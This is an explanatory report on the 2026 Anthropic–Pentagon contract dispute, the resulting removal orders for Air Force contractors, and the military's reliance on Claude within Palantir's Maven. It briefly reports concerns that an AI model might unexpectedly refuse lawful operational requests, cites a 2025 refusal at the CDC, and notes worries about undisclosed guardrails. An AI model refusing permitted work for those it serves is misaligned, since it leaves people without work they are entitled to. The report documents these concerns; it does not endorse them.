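# Why the US Air Force rescinded its order to remove Anthropic software in August 2026

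## The dispute that led to the ban, July 2025 to March 2026

In July 2026 the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to remove all products of the AI company Anthropic by 1 September. In August the Air Force reportedly told contractors to hold off. There is no agreed account of why. The removal order grew out of a contract dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

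### What Anthropic supplied

Anthropic makes Claude, a family of large language models. These programs are trained on vast amounts of text and can answer questions, write software and, when given tools, carry out tasks on their own. US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in November 2024 through the software company Palantir, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers that could analyze Top Secret documents. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to bring AI into more of the department's work. Google, OpenAI and xAI each won an award of the same size, according to the Congressional Research Service's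 *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

Of the four companies, only Anthropic had a model on the Pentagon's classified networks. In February 2026 the military still used ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok only on unclassified systems. This was partly because the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency had granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month review. Sales effort also mattered, as Anthropic's rivals had been slower to send engineers to work alongside the customer. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering and the Pentagon's negotiator in the dispute, as saying Anthropic had become "deeply embedded" in the department. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* reports that a senior administration official conceded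 in February 2026 that the other companies' models were "just behind" in specialized government uses.

### "All lawful uses" and two exclusions

Claude came with a usage policy, a contractual list of prohibited uses. The version for the Pentagon's suppliers was looser than the commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The disagreement began in the fall of 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on the department's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the ones on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order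 on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every department contract for AI services.

Michael gave the fullest account of his side in a podcast interview, which the military blogger CDR Salamander (2026) transcribed in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War*. He said that when he took over the AI portfolio, he read the existing contracts and found 25 pages of restrictions, including bans on using Claude for battlefield management or for defense against a missile attack. He compared the software to an aircraft, saying the Pentagon does not let Boeing or Lockheed tell it where to fly a plane it has bought. This is the department's best argument, because commanders answer to elected officials and to the law for what they do, while a supplier that can forbid a lawful operation has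 some military authority without answering to anyone for it. The official who spoke to Axios also raised a practical problem, saying that the two excluded categories had wide gray areas and that the military could not bargain over individual cases or risk Claude unexpectedly blocking one.

Michael tested the point with hypothetical attacks. In one, a drone swarm approaches a base where a thousand soldiers are asleep, and AI sorts decoys from real drones and aims a laser. By his account, Anthropic's representatives thought they could work something out. In another, a Chinese hypersonic missile leaves two minutes to respond, and he said their answer was to call them. *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) placed the exchange in early December 2025 and reported that Michael was outraged by the answer from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief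 executive. *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) called the two sides' accounts of the conversation "starkly different", and Michael acknowledges that Anthropic denied his.

In a sworn declaration, he said more soberly that, at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits. The District Court treated this as an offer to relax the policy, and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions. Offering exceptions by telephone was a concession in the negotiations, but it would also give Anthropic a veto over an officer who had only two minutes to act.

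The Pentagon grew more worried after the January 2026 raid that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Officials said an Anthropic executive had asked someone at Palantir, in a way that implied disapproval, whether the military had used Claude in the raid. Anthropic denied discussing specific operations with the department, or with industry partners beyond routine technical matters. Michael recalled asking Hegseth what would happen if the software went down, or refused a request, during the next such fight. Ma reported that Michael called it a "whoa moment" for the Pentagon's leadership, who saw how much they depended on a single supplier.

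That story combines two separate fears. The first is that Anthropic might switch Claude off or tamper with it during an operation. According to evidence later filed in court, which the government did not rebut, once a model is running on military systems, Anthropic cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or see what users type. The second fear is that the model itself might refuse. That had happened once, in 2025, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, although the agency was using the ordinary commercial Claude. Parloff (2026), reporting live in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, noted that the government's lawyer built on this second fear at a hearing in July 2026, arguing that an AI model is opaque in a way a rifle is not, so each new version might carry an undisclosed guardrail. This is a serious problem for any military buyer of AI, but it applies to OpenAI's and Google's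 models as much as to Claude.

Anthropic made a legal argument about surveillance and a technical one about weapons. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued on 26 February that the law had not caught up with what AI makes possible. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI can combine them into a comprehensive picture of a person's life, and do so for very large numbers of people. A promise to use Claude only lawfully would therefore not rule this out. On weapons, he wrote that partially autonomous ones, like those used in Ukraine, were vital to defending democracy, and that fully autonomous ones, which select and attack targets with no human involved, might one day prove critical. He objected to the latter only because current models were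 too unreliable. He had offered to work with the department on improving them, but said it had not accepted.

The Pentagon replied that the restrictions were unnecessary because the law already forbade mass surveillance of Americans and internal policy already restricted fully autonomous weapons. "At some level, you have to trust your military to do the right thing," Michael said, as quoted in CBS News' *Pentagon formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The argument about weapons is weak because the policy, Directive 3000.09, does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human to approve each target. It sets out an approval process and requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department can also rewrite the directive, provided it notifies the defense committees in Congress within 30 days, according to the Congressional Research Service. Under an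 "all lawful uses" clause, the limit on autonomous weapons would therefore have been largely up to the department. Whether that is a flaw or the clause's purpose depends on who should hold that power, and the two sides never came close to agreeing on this.

Michael and Amodei traded drafts by email from early December 2025 to early March 2026, and the emails became public in the court record at the end of June 2026. Amodei wrote on 15 January that his proposals came from knowing how the models behave, "not second-guessing" the department's expertise. Michael found the guardrails "just not workable" and offered "one more chance to align on core principles", according to The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026). He also rejected any line between defensive and offensive weapons. On 15 February Amodei wrote that some of Anthropic's intent "may have gotten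 lost in the back and forth on legal language", in a message reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026).

Michael offered a compromise, under which the contract would acknowledge the existing laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic said the offer was "paired with legalese" that let the military disregard the guardrails, and Amodei told Michael that the Pentagon's draft seemed to "completely remove our redlines". Amodei offered more than once to help the department move to another supplier. The Next Web reported that Michael's financial disclosures showed he had held stock in xAI, an Anthropic competitor.

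### The ultimatum and the February ban

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". Otherwise, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and shut it out of work with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

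Amodei called the two threats "inherently contradictory", since one treats the company as a security risk and the other treats its product as indispensable. But they make sense together as a way to put pressure on Anthropic in negotiations. A defense official told Axios that the Pentagon was still talking to Anthropic only because "we need them and we need them now".

On 26 February Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, President Trump wrote on Truth Social, his social media platform, that every federal agency must "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology. He gave agencies such as the Department of War six months, until the end of August, to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help.

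A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X. He accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and directed his department to designate it a supply-chain risk. He also alarmed contractors by declaring that, effective immediately, nobody doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Neither man cited a statute. Defense One's *Trump directs government to ‘immediately cease’ using Anthropic technology* pointed out that Hegseth did not explain why a supply-chain risk could stay on classified networks for up to six more months.

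OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement shortly afterwards. The Council on Foreign Relations noted that OpenAI listed three red lines, two of which covered mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. In an internal memo that soon leaked, Amodei told his staff that the safeguards were "safety theater". He later apologized for the memo's tone.

Negotiations continued after the ban. On the morning of 4 March, after Hegseth had already signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei a revised text, writing "I think we are very close here". The next day, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reopens Talks with Pentagon After AI Safety Feud* (2026) reported that discussions had resumed. After Amodei confirmed this publicly, Michael wrote on X that there was no active negotiation, according to Fortune (2026).

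### The designation and what it means in law

Michael wrote a four-page risk memo dated 2 March. Hegseth issued the determination and signed letters to Anthropic dated 3 March, the date the court gives for the designation. Anthropic received the letters on 4 March. *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) confirmed this on 5 March, and the press reported the designation the same day.

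There were two letters because Hegseth had invoked two statutes. One was 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which covers the Pentagon's purchases for sensitive systems. The other was 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* sets out. Challenges under the second statute go to a different court, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March.

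Congress wrote Section 3252 out of concern that suppliers might slip counterfeit parts or malicious code into military networks. The law defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an adversary could sabotage a national security system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise undermine it. National security systems include those used for intelligence, command of forces or weapons. The secretary may exclude a supplier that poses such a risk from contracts and subcontracts for those systems. This power does not extend to other agencies, and it does not let the secretary order every defense contractor to cut its ties with the supplier.

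The statute also requires the secretary to first consult procurement officials, determine in writing that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and explain this to committees of Congress. Pentagon regulations also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. In Anthropic's case, Michael wrote it himself while still negotiating with the company. He attributed the rising risk to Anthropic's contract terms, the "approval role" he believed it had claimed, its question about a military operation, and its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". As of September 2026, no other American company had received the designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

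Hegseth's ban on "any commercial activity" went far beyond all this. Read literally, it would have disqualified a defense contractor for running its customer-service chatbot on Claude. Anthropic objected the same day, arguing in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) that Hegseth had no authority for such a ban and that a designation could affect only the use of Claude on Pentagon contracts. Michael said much the same a week later. Semafor reported that he told a podcast Boeing could use Claude to build commercial jets but not fighter jets.

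The government retreated further in court. Its lawyer agreed in March that the Pentagon would not terminate contractors for using Claude on other work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded that he also agreed that a contractor could use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, under a general license to write software for a national security system. Anthropic itself had assumed that a designation would go further and cover all use of Claude on defense contracts. By the summer the government had conceded that the "any commercial activity" order had no statutory basis.

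Hegseth never withdrew the post, however, and at the March hearing the government's lawyer declined to accept an injunction against it. On 5 March the department's chief information officer had sent out a removal memo that applied the prohibition to all contracts with the defense industry, without limiting it to national security systems. The post, the statute and the memo each set out a different ban. Trade associations told the District Court that their members faced "a compliance crisis with no clear guidance on applicable requirements". More than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers contacted the company about the measures. Defense contractors began assessing their reliance on Claude, and many looked to end it, before a judge suspended the measures on 26 March.

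## How the removal order reached Air Force contractors, March to July 2026

Hegseth announced the ban in a post on X, but defense contractors take their instructions from their contracts and the officials who manage those contracts. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which develops technology for the Air Force and the Space Force, did not send its contractors a formal notice until more than four months later. Four documents connect the Pentagon's ban to that notice. CBS News obtained the first in March, and the trade publication Breaking Defense reported on the other three in July.

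| Date (2026) | Issued by | Directed at | Removal deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March | Defense Department chief information officer | Senior leaders across the department | 2 September |
| 2 April | Defense Department chief information officer | Senior leaders across the department | 29 September |
| 21 May | Air Force | The whole service | None reported |
| 9 July | AFRL | AFRL's contractors | 1 September |

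### The two Pentagon memos

Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer (CIO), oversees its computer systems and networks. Her first memo is dated 6 March, although the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dates it to 5 March. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reported that it went out to senior leaders the following Monday, the day Anthropic filed its lawsuits. Davies gave them 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all of the department's systems, including those for nuclear weapons, missile defense and cyber warfare. The court noted that they also had to remove the products from the lists and marketplaces the department uses to buy technology. Her stated reason was that Anthropic's AI "presents an unacceptable supply chain risk".

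Davies addressed the memo only to government officials. She told contracting officers, who have the authority to sign and change government contracts, to notify contractors within 30 days. She wanted the restriction in "all current and future contracts", and contractors had to confirm in writing within 180 days that they had complied. She prohibited waivers, though she alone could grant rare exemptions. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), in which four technology trade associations backed Anthropic in court, gives the fullest account of these terms.

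Davies issued a second memo on 2 April. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026), it repeated the first almost word for word but no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk". It also restarted the 180 days, which moved the deadline from 2 September to 29 September. An official website for reporting compliance showed the new date. Both deadlines fell after 27 August, the end of the six months that Trump and Hegseth had allowed in February.

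Breaking Defense gave no reason for the missing phrase, and the Pentagon did not answer its request for comment. The timing of a court order may explain it. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin suspended Hegseth's post and one of his two designations, but she put her order on hold for a week to let the government appeal, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ to Appeal Court Order Halting Trump’s Ban on Anthropic AI* (2026). The hold ran out on 2 April, the date of the second memo. The order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) gave the government until 6 April to certify that it was complying.

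Lin had left the Pentagon free to change AI suppliers by lawful means, so a plain instruction to remove Claude was easier to defend than one based on a finding she had just suspended. The injunction may well be why Davies dropped the phrase, though this is an inference from the dates and the wording. But the injunction did not affect Hegseth's other designation, under Section 4713, which the Pentagon had justified with much the same evidence. Davies could have kept the phrase and relied on that statute.

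Section 4713 gave the Pentagon a legal basis for continuing with removal. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the Section 4713 designation while it heard Anthropic's case, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Civilian agencies had meanwhile begun to restore access to Anthropic's products. The General Services Administration, which buys technology for much of the government, announced on 3 April that it was making them available again.

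For contractors, the designation still in effect, under Section 4713, was also the broader of the two. The suspended designation, under Section 3252, concerns national security systems. Section 4713 applies through a standard clause in nearly all federal contracts and covers anything a company uses to perform the contract. In its brief, TechNet put the resulting question as "is Claude touching, in any way, anything we do to perform this contract?" The government's March concession about writing military software with Claude applied only to Section 3252, so a contractor could not safely rely on it in July.

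### The Air Force order and the laboratory's notice

The Air Force issued its own order on 21 May, seven weeks after the second memo and eleven weeks after the first. The order was less than a page long and referred to "the recent directive from the DoW CIO". Breaking Defense did not say who signed it. It found no explanation for the delay, but suggested that each level of the hierarchy had needed time to draft its own plan.

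On 9 July, another seven weeks later, AFRL sent contractors a notice to "formally notify" them of a department-wide requirement. They had to find every use of Anthropic's products in their systems, report it by 1 August and finish removing the products by 1 September. AFRL set its deadline four weeks before the Pentagon's to leave time for processing and for "any necessary modifications to your contract".

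By 9 July, 98 of the Pentagon's 180 days had passed. A contractor that first heard of the requirement that day had 23 days to search its systems for Anthropic software and 54 days to remove it. Some had heard earlier, since AFRL told anyone who had answered a previous request to disregard the new one. In a brief filed on 22 April, TechNet had complained that contractors elsewhere in the defense industry were having to begin the work within days or weeks, while the Pentagon gave itself 180 days.

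As a single laboratory, AFRL could withdraw only its own notice. If it told its contractors to hold off, they would no longer have to meet the 1 September date, but the May order would still apply across the Air Force. If the Air Force withdrew the May order, its contractors would still face the Pentagon's deadline of 29 September. Only Davies or her superiors could lift that deadline, and doing so would also remove the stated basis for the two lower orders. Even then, any restriction a contracting officer had already written into a contract would remain until someone changed the contract. Telling contractors to hold off also differs from rescinding an order, because it can postpone the work while leaving the requirement in place.

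### Finding, reporting and removing Claude

AFRL's contractors reported their findings on an online form hosted by Microsoft. They had to account for anything "provided by Anthropic, PBC, and its subordinate, subsidiaries, or affiliated offices or entities". Taken literally, this wording covered a company's whole computer system, including work outside defense, which the government had conceded the ban did not cover. The law firm Mayer Brown's *DoW's Anthropic Ban Goes Live* (2026), published six days after AFRL's notice, advised contractors to state exactly which contracts and systems they had checked and to promise no more than they had verified.

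Some reports were due well before 1 August. According to Mayer Brown, a contractor whose contract contains the Section 4713 clause generally has to make reasonable inquiries, report any covered use within three business days of finding it and plan how to reduce the risk. If such a contractor discovered Claude in its Air Force work on Friday 10 July, it would have had to report it by Wednesday 15 July.

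Claude was hardest to find inside other companies' products. Taft's *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products* (2026), another law firm's guide, advised contractors to check subscription software, programming tools and AI assistants as well as their direct use, and to check whether they had used Claude to draft their bids.

Suppose an AFRL contractor is developing software to analyze sensor data, and a subcontractor supplies a tool that summarizes the test reports. The tool sends each report to a cloud service that offers dozens of AI models, and the subcontractor has chosen Claude. The contractor pays the subcontractor and the subcontractor pays the cloud company, so neither has an account with Anthropic. The contractor won't find Anthropic's name by searching its own computers and invoices. It has to ask the subcontractor which model the tool uses, and the subcontractor may have to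 ask its own suppliers.

To replace Claude in the tool, the subcontractor has to choose another model, adapt the tool's instructions to that model and check that the summaries are still accurate. If the tool needs a government security certification, the subcontractor may have to test it again. If any of this raises the price or delays delivery, the contractor may need AFRL to modify the contract. A company that waited to start until it had filed its report on 1 August would have had 31 days for all of this.

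Code that Claude has already written is even harder to deal with. If the subcontractor's programmers used Claude to write part of the tool, the finished code runs without any connection to Anthropic and may not show where it came from. TechNet's brief argued that contractors often cannot tell which lines Claude helped write, and that they cannot cleanly extract such code once it is part of a larger program. The security risk is also different. Anthropic cannot change the code afterwards, but any flaw introduced when Claude wrote it would remain even if Claude were removed from the programmers' computers.

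### Conflicting forms

Prime contractors, which hold contracts directly with the government, had to get answers from their own suppliers. In April, General Atomics, which makes military drones, sent its suppliers a letter, *GA Supplier Notification Regarding Anthropic* (2026), telling them to read the Pentagon memo, review their orders and take whatever steps they needed to comply. The letter still described Anthropic's products as "an unacceptable supply chain risk", the phrase that Davies dropped on 2 April. It also said that nothing in it authorized suppliers to depart from the terms of their orders. Suppliers therefore had to remove Claude and still deliver exactly what they had promised, which probably made it harder to charge General Atomics for the extra work.

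By July contractors were receiving requests from several agencies and offices at once. Mayer Brown found that deadlines and demands differed, even between offices within the same agency. Some offices asked only whether a contractor currently used Claude, while others demanded a written commitment to remove it by a fixed date. One form was so badly drafted that a contractor could arguably have ticked either box.

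Prime contractors made this worse by writing their own forms. Some forms required a subcontractor either to certify, after auditing its systems and suppliers, that it used no Anthropic products, or to admit that it did and attach a plan for removing them. Others asked whether the subcontractor planned to adopt Claude. Many questionnaires cited the False Statements Act, the federal law against lying to the government, and Mayer Brown warned that a careless or incomplete answer could carry legal risk. In the example above, a subcontractor would have signed a false statement if it certified that it used no Anthropic products without asking which model its tool called.

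Some requests also went further than the contracts allowed. Mayer Brown noted that some contracts did not contain the relevant supply-chain clause. A contractor without the clause could ask the government for the legal basis of the request, but that meant questioning a customer it wanted to keep.

### Cost and uncertainty

How hard Claude was to replace depended on what a company used it for. Labrynth, which makes AI software for permits and compliance paperwork, had built its products on Claude. Its head of product and AI, Harold Schultz Neto, said the company switched its customers to Google's Gemini after Trump's order, according to Washington Technology's *Vendors struggle to navigate the Anthropic ban's fallout*. It made the change within about five weeks. Labrynth kept using Claude for its own programming, where Schultz Neto was more worried about losing it. An industry representative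 told the same publication that other companies used Claude only to review their code or test its security, and did not know whether the ban covered those uses.

TechNet's brief described much slower replacements. According to the brief, some companies would need at least six months of development and model training to match the security they had with Claude, more than three times the 54 days between AFRL's notice and its deadline. Many had found no workable substitute for some of their uses. But the brief named none of these companies and did not estimate their costs in dollars, and the associations behind it were asking a court to strike down the designation. The brief is good evidence that some replacements were hard, but it doesn't show how many were.

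Companies lacked official guidance from the start. In the spring, the industry representative said that companies most often asked whether anyone had seen an official policy, and that no one had. Another contracting source feared that the government would use suspension or debarment, its powers to bar a company from federal contracts, against firms that did not share its priorities. A senior government official said that technology vendors had long held the upper hand over the government, which was now setting clearer expectations, and that most companies were adapting. The conflicting forms of July cast doubt on the official's claim that expectations were clearer.

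Contractors could try to recover some of their costs. Mayer Brown advised them to record the extra labor and delay, since these might support a request for an equitable adjustment, a change to a contract's price or schedule. JD Supra's *Don't Panic! How Federal Contractors Should Navigate the Anthropic Designation* urged companies to keep those records as the costs arose. It also warned against rushing to remove Claude from systems that hold classified or other sensitive government information. A hasty change could weaken a system's security faster than it solved the compliance problem.

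The courts had not made a final ruling on either designation when AFRL sent its notice. Breaking Defense pointed out that if the government lost, a judge could require agencies and contractors to undo much of the work they were rushing to finish. Mayer Brown told contractors to confirm the scope and legal basis of any unclear demand before making an irreversible change. Contractors risked either paying to replace software that a court might soon let them keep or missing the September deadline while they waited for a ruling.

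## Military and NSA reliance on Claude while the ban was in force

One explanation for the August reversal is that the military could not easily do without Claude. The first evidence comes from two operations in early 2026, one before the ban and one that started the day after it.

### Venezuela and Iran

US forces used Claude during the January raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment*, but Axios did not report what Claude was used for. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds only that the military used Claude through an unspecified Palantir system. The raid is evidence that commanders were willing to use Claude in a sensitive operation, but not that they needed it.

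The US air and missile campaign against Iran began on 28 February, the day after Trump and Hegseth announced the ban. Semafor's *US military is using Claude in Iran amid Anthropic feud* (2026) reported that the Pentagon used Claude in the attack within hours of banning it. Olson's *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (2026) cited the Wall Street Journal's report that US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios".

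The News' *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), a partial reprint of a Washington Post report, described Claude as part of the Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for intelligence analysis and targeting. The military used Maven to help strike 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign. Two of the Post's sources said that most parts of the military used Claude and Maven together every day and would continue to do so until a replacement was ready. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the Post also reported that the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance.

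A source who knew Claude's military uses told CBS News that its main task was to sift through large numbers of intelligence reports, summarize them and find patterns faster than a human analyst could. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS that the military was processing about a thousand potential targets a day and striking most of them, with a human still involved in the decisions.

These accounts differ partly because some describe Maven as a whole and others describe Claude, which is one component. Maven also uses computer vision, software that finds objects such as vehicles in drone and satellite images. According to CSIS, Maven let the military strike ten times as many targets on the first day as it could have without the platform. The only figure for what language models themselves contributed comes from an unnamed intelligence official cited by CSIS, who said they made targeting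 five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision.

Another often-cited result came too early for Claude to have contributed. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army unit using Maven needed about 20 people to match the best targeting team of the Iraq war, which had more than 2,000. Palantir announced only in November 2024 that it was bringing Claude to classified networks.

All these figures measure speed, not accuracy. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reported White House figures of more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days. Klare also described a strike on a girls' school in Minab that killed more than 170 people, most of them children. It is unclear whether AI played any role, and officials told the New York Times that human error was the more likely cause. The reports from Iran establish that the military relied on Claude to work quickly,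 but they give little evidence of how good its targeting advice was.

### How Palantir built Claude into Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in surveillance footage. Google left the project in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir became the main contractor. The Maven Smart System now combines drone video, radar, intercepted communications and other sources on one map. An officer can select a target, compare the available aircraft or weapons by distance and time to strike, and order the attack. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said this had previously taken eight or nine systems.

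Claude works inside Maven through Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform, software that connects language models to Maven's data. CSIS describes three tools in the platform. One analyzes documents that users upload, another provides assistants for particular jobs, and the third lets people without programming skills build automated functions. All three need a language model. Palantir's commercial customers can choose the model from a catalog, and the company says its software works with many models. On classified networks, however, Maven had used only Claude.

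Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026) reported that Maven used many prompts and workflows that developers had built with Claude Code. Prompts, the instructions given to a model, may work well with one model and badly with another. One source said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven as well as replace the model. Reuters could not determine how long that would take.

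Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* reported that replacing Claude would require military users to change how they fed data into the models, check that the replacements performed as expected, and reconsider how they shared data with intelligence agencies, which used Claude widely. A defense official said that Claude had reached classified networks first partly because it was the easiest model to run on Amazon's cloud, the largest part of the Pentagon's cloud system for warfighting. Google, OpenAI and xAI mainly used other clouds.

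Some of this testing would have happened anyway. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested every new Claude model before approving it, using prompts that imitated real tasks, so the Pentagon already had a procedure for checking an unfamiliar model. Rebuilding the prompts, workflows and data connections around a replacement was probably a larger burden than testing it.

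Maven's contracts were worth far more than Anthropic's $200 million agreement. Palantir won a five-year contract worth up to $480 million in May 2024. A year later the Pentagon raised the limit by $795 million, to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029, according to DefenseScoop's *‘Growing demand’ sparks DOD to raise Palantir’s Maven contract* (2025). Maven then had more than 20,000 active users. CSIS put the number at about 80,000 a year later, assuming it kept doubling every six months, as Palantir claimed. These figures measure the military's commitment to Maven rather than to Claude.

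On 9 March, three days after the date on Davies' first removal memo, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a program of record, which gives it a permanent place in the budget. Every regional command already used Maven, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). The Pentagon was expanding Maven while ordering the removal of Claude from it, so its leaders evidently believed that Maven could keep working without Claude.

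### Staff who did not want to switch

In March, Pentagon staff, former officials and IT contractors told Reuters that they were reluctant to follow the order to give up Claude, which they considered better than the alternatives. One contractor said that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. An official said that some staff had gone back to searching large datasets by hand, with tools such as Microsoft Excel. The official said staff were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this", but thought the change was wasteful.

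Many people in the department had also been writing software with Claude Code. A senior official said losing it frustrated developers, but thought they should not rely on a single tool. Others had used Claude to create agents, programs that carry out a series of tasks with little supervision, and would lose those agents if they moved to another company's system. A Pentagon technologist said some staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to build automated workflows.

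Some of the delay came from doubt that the ban would last. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to move slowly, betting that Anthropic and the government would settle before the six months ran out. Officials and contractors were debating whether to switch immediately to OpenAI, Google or xAI, or to remove Claude in a way that would let them restore it quickly. An office that expects a ban to be lifted has good reason to wait, even if another model would work as well, because switching might mean rebuilding its systems twice.

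Reuters did not say how many offices were delaying, but its interviews show resistance in ordinary office work and programming as well as in combat operations. The interviews are therefore more relevant to research contractors than the reports about Iran are.

### Estimates of how long replacement would take

Before the ban, a senior Pentagon official told Axios that removing Claude would be "an enormous pain in the ass". Estimates of how long it would take ranged from a few months to a year and a half. People familiar with the dispute gave theirs to Defense One just before the ban. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported Stanley's estimate on 17 March. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted insiders' estimates later that month, and Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, gave his to Reuters.

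| Who gave the estimate | Reported by | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| People familiar with the dispute | Defense One | Three months or longer before classified networks had an equally powerful tool; possibly twelve months or longer to replace what Claude did |
| Cameron Stanley, Pentagon AI chief | Bloomberg | More than a month just to start moving off the products in use in Iran |
| Unnamed insiders | Axios | Possibly months before rival models came close to Claude for warfare |
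| Joe Saunders, RunSafe Security | Air Force Times | 12 to 18 months to certify a new system in place of an old one |

The estimates cover different tasks. Saunders was talking about certifying an entire new system, whereas Maven needed a new model and some rebuilding inside a system the military already used. The Axios estimate was about the quality of rival models, which can improve during the technical work.

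Replacing Claude in Maven took less time than the longest estimates. Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, said in September that Maven had moved off Claude "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He had good reason to describe the move as a success, but the most important known military use of Claude had probably ended, or nearly ended, by the August reversal.

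### Exemptions for critical missions

Under the Pentagon's removal memo, only Davies could grant exemptions to keep using Claude. She wrote that she would consider them only for "mission-critical activities directly supporting national security operations where no viable alternative exists". The part of the department requesting an exemption had to send her a comprehensive plan for reducing the risk. These terms probably remained in force after April, since Breaking Defense found her second memo almost identical.

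A command using Claude to choose targets in Iran could have made a strong case for an exemption in March, when the classified networks had no comparable model. Most research contractors would have struggled to meet the test. A company that uses Claude to write test software for a new sensor is not directly supporting an operation, and it can usually find another programming tool, even if a worse one. It would also have needed someone in the Air Force to apply on its behalf. None of the reporting on the memos mentions Davies granting an exemption.

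### The National Security Agency

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect government networks, is part of the Defense Department. On 19 April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the NSA was using Mythos Preview, a restricted Anthropic model known for finding weaknesses in software. Two sources told Axios about the NSA's use of the model, and one said that others in the department were using it too. Axios could not establish what the NSA did with it. Other organizations with access mainly used it to search their own systems for exploitable flaws.

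The NSA and the Pentagon did not confirm Axios's report. Reuters could not immediately verify it (*National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports*, 2026) and still described the Pentagon's access as unclear on 1 May. By June, Breaking Defense was reporting the NSA's use of Mythos as fact.

Nobody has publicly explained what authority the NSA had. The phase-out let agencies keep using Anthropic's products for six months, but Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, well after the ban, so the NSA was adding an Anthropic product when it was supposed to be removing them. Davies could have granted an exemption, since finding flaws in government networks might well count as a critical mission, but this is a guess, and Axios mentioned no exemption.

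### The June memorandum

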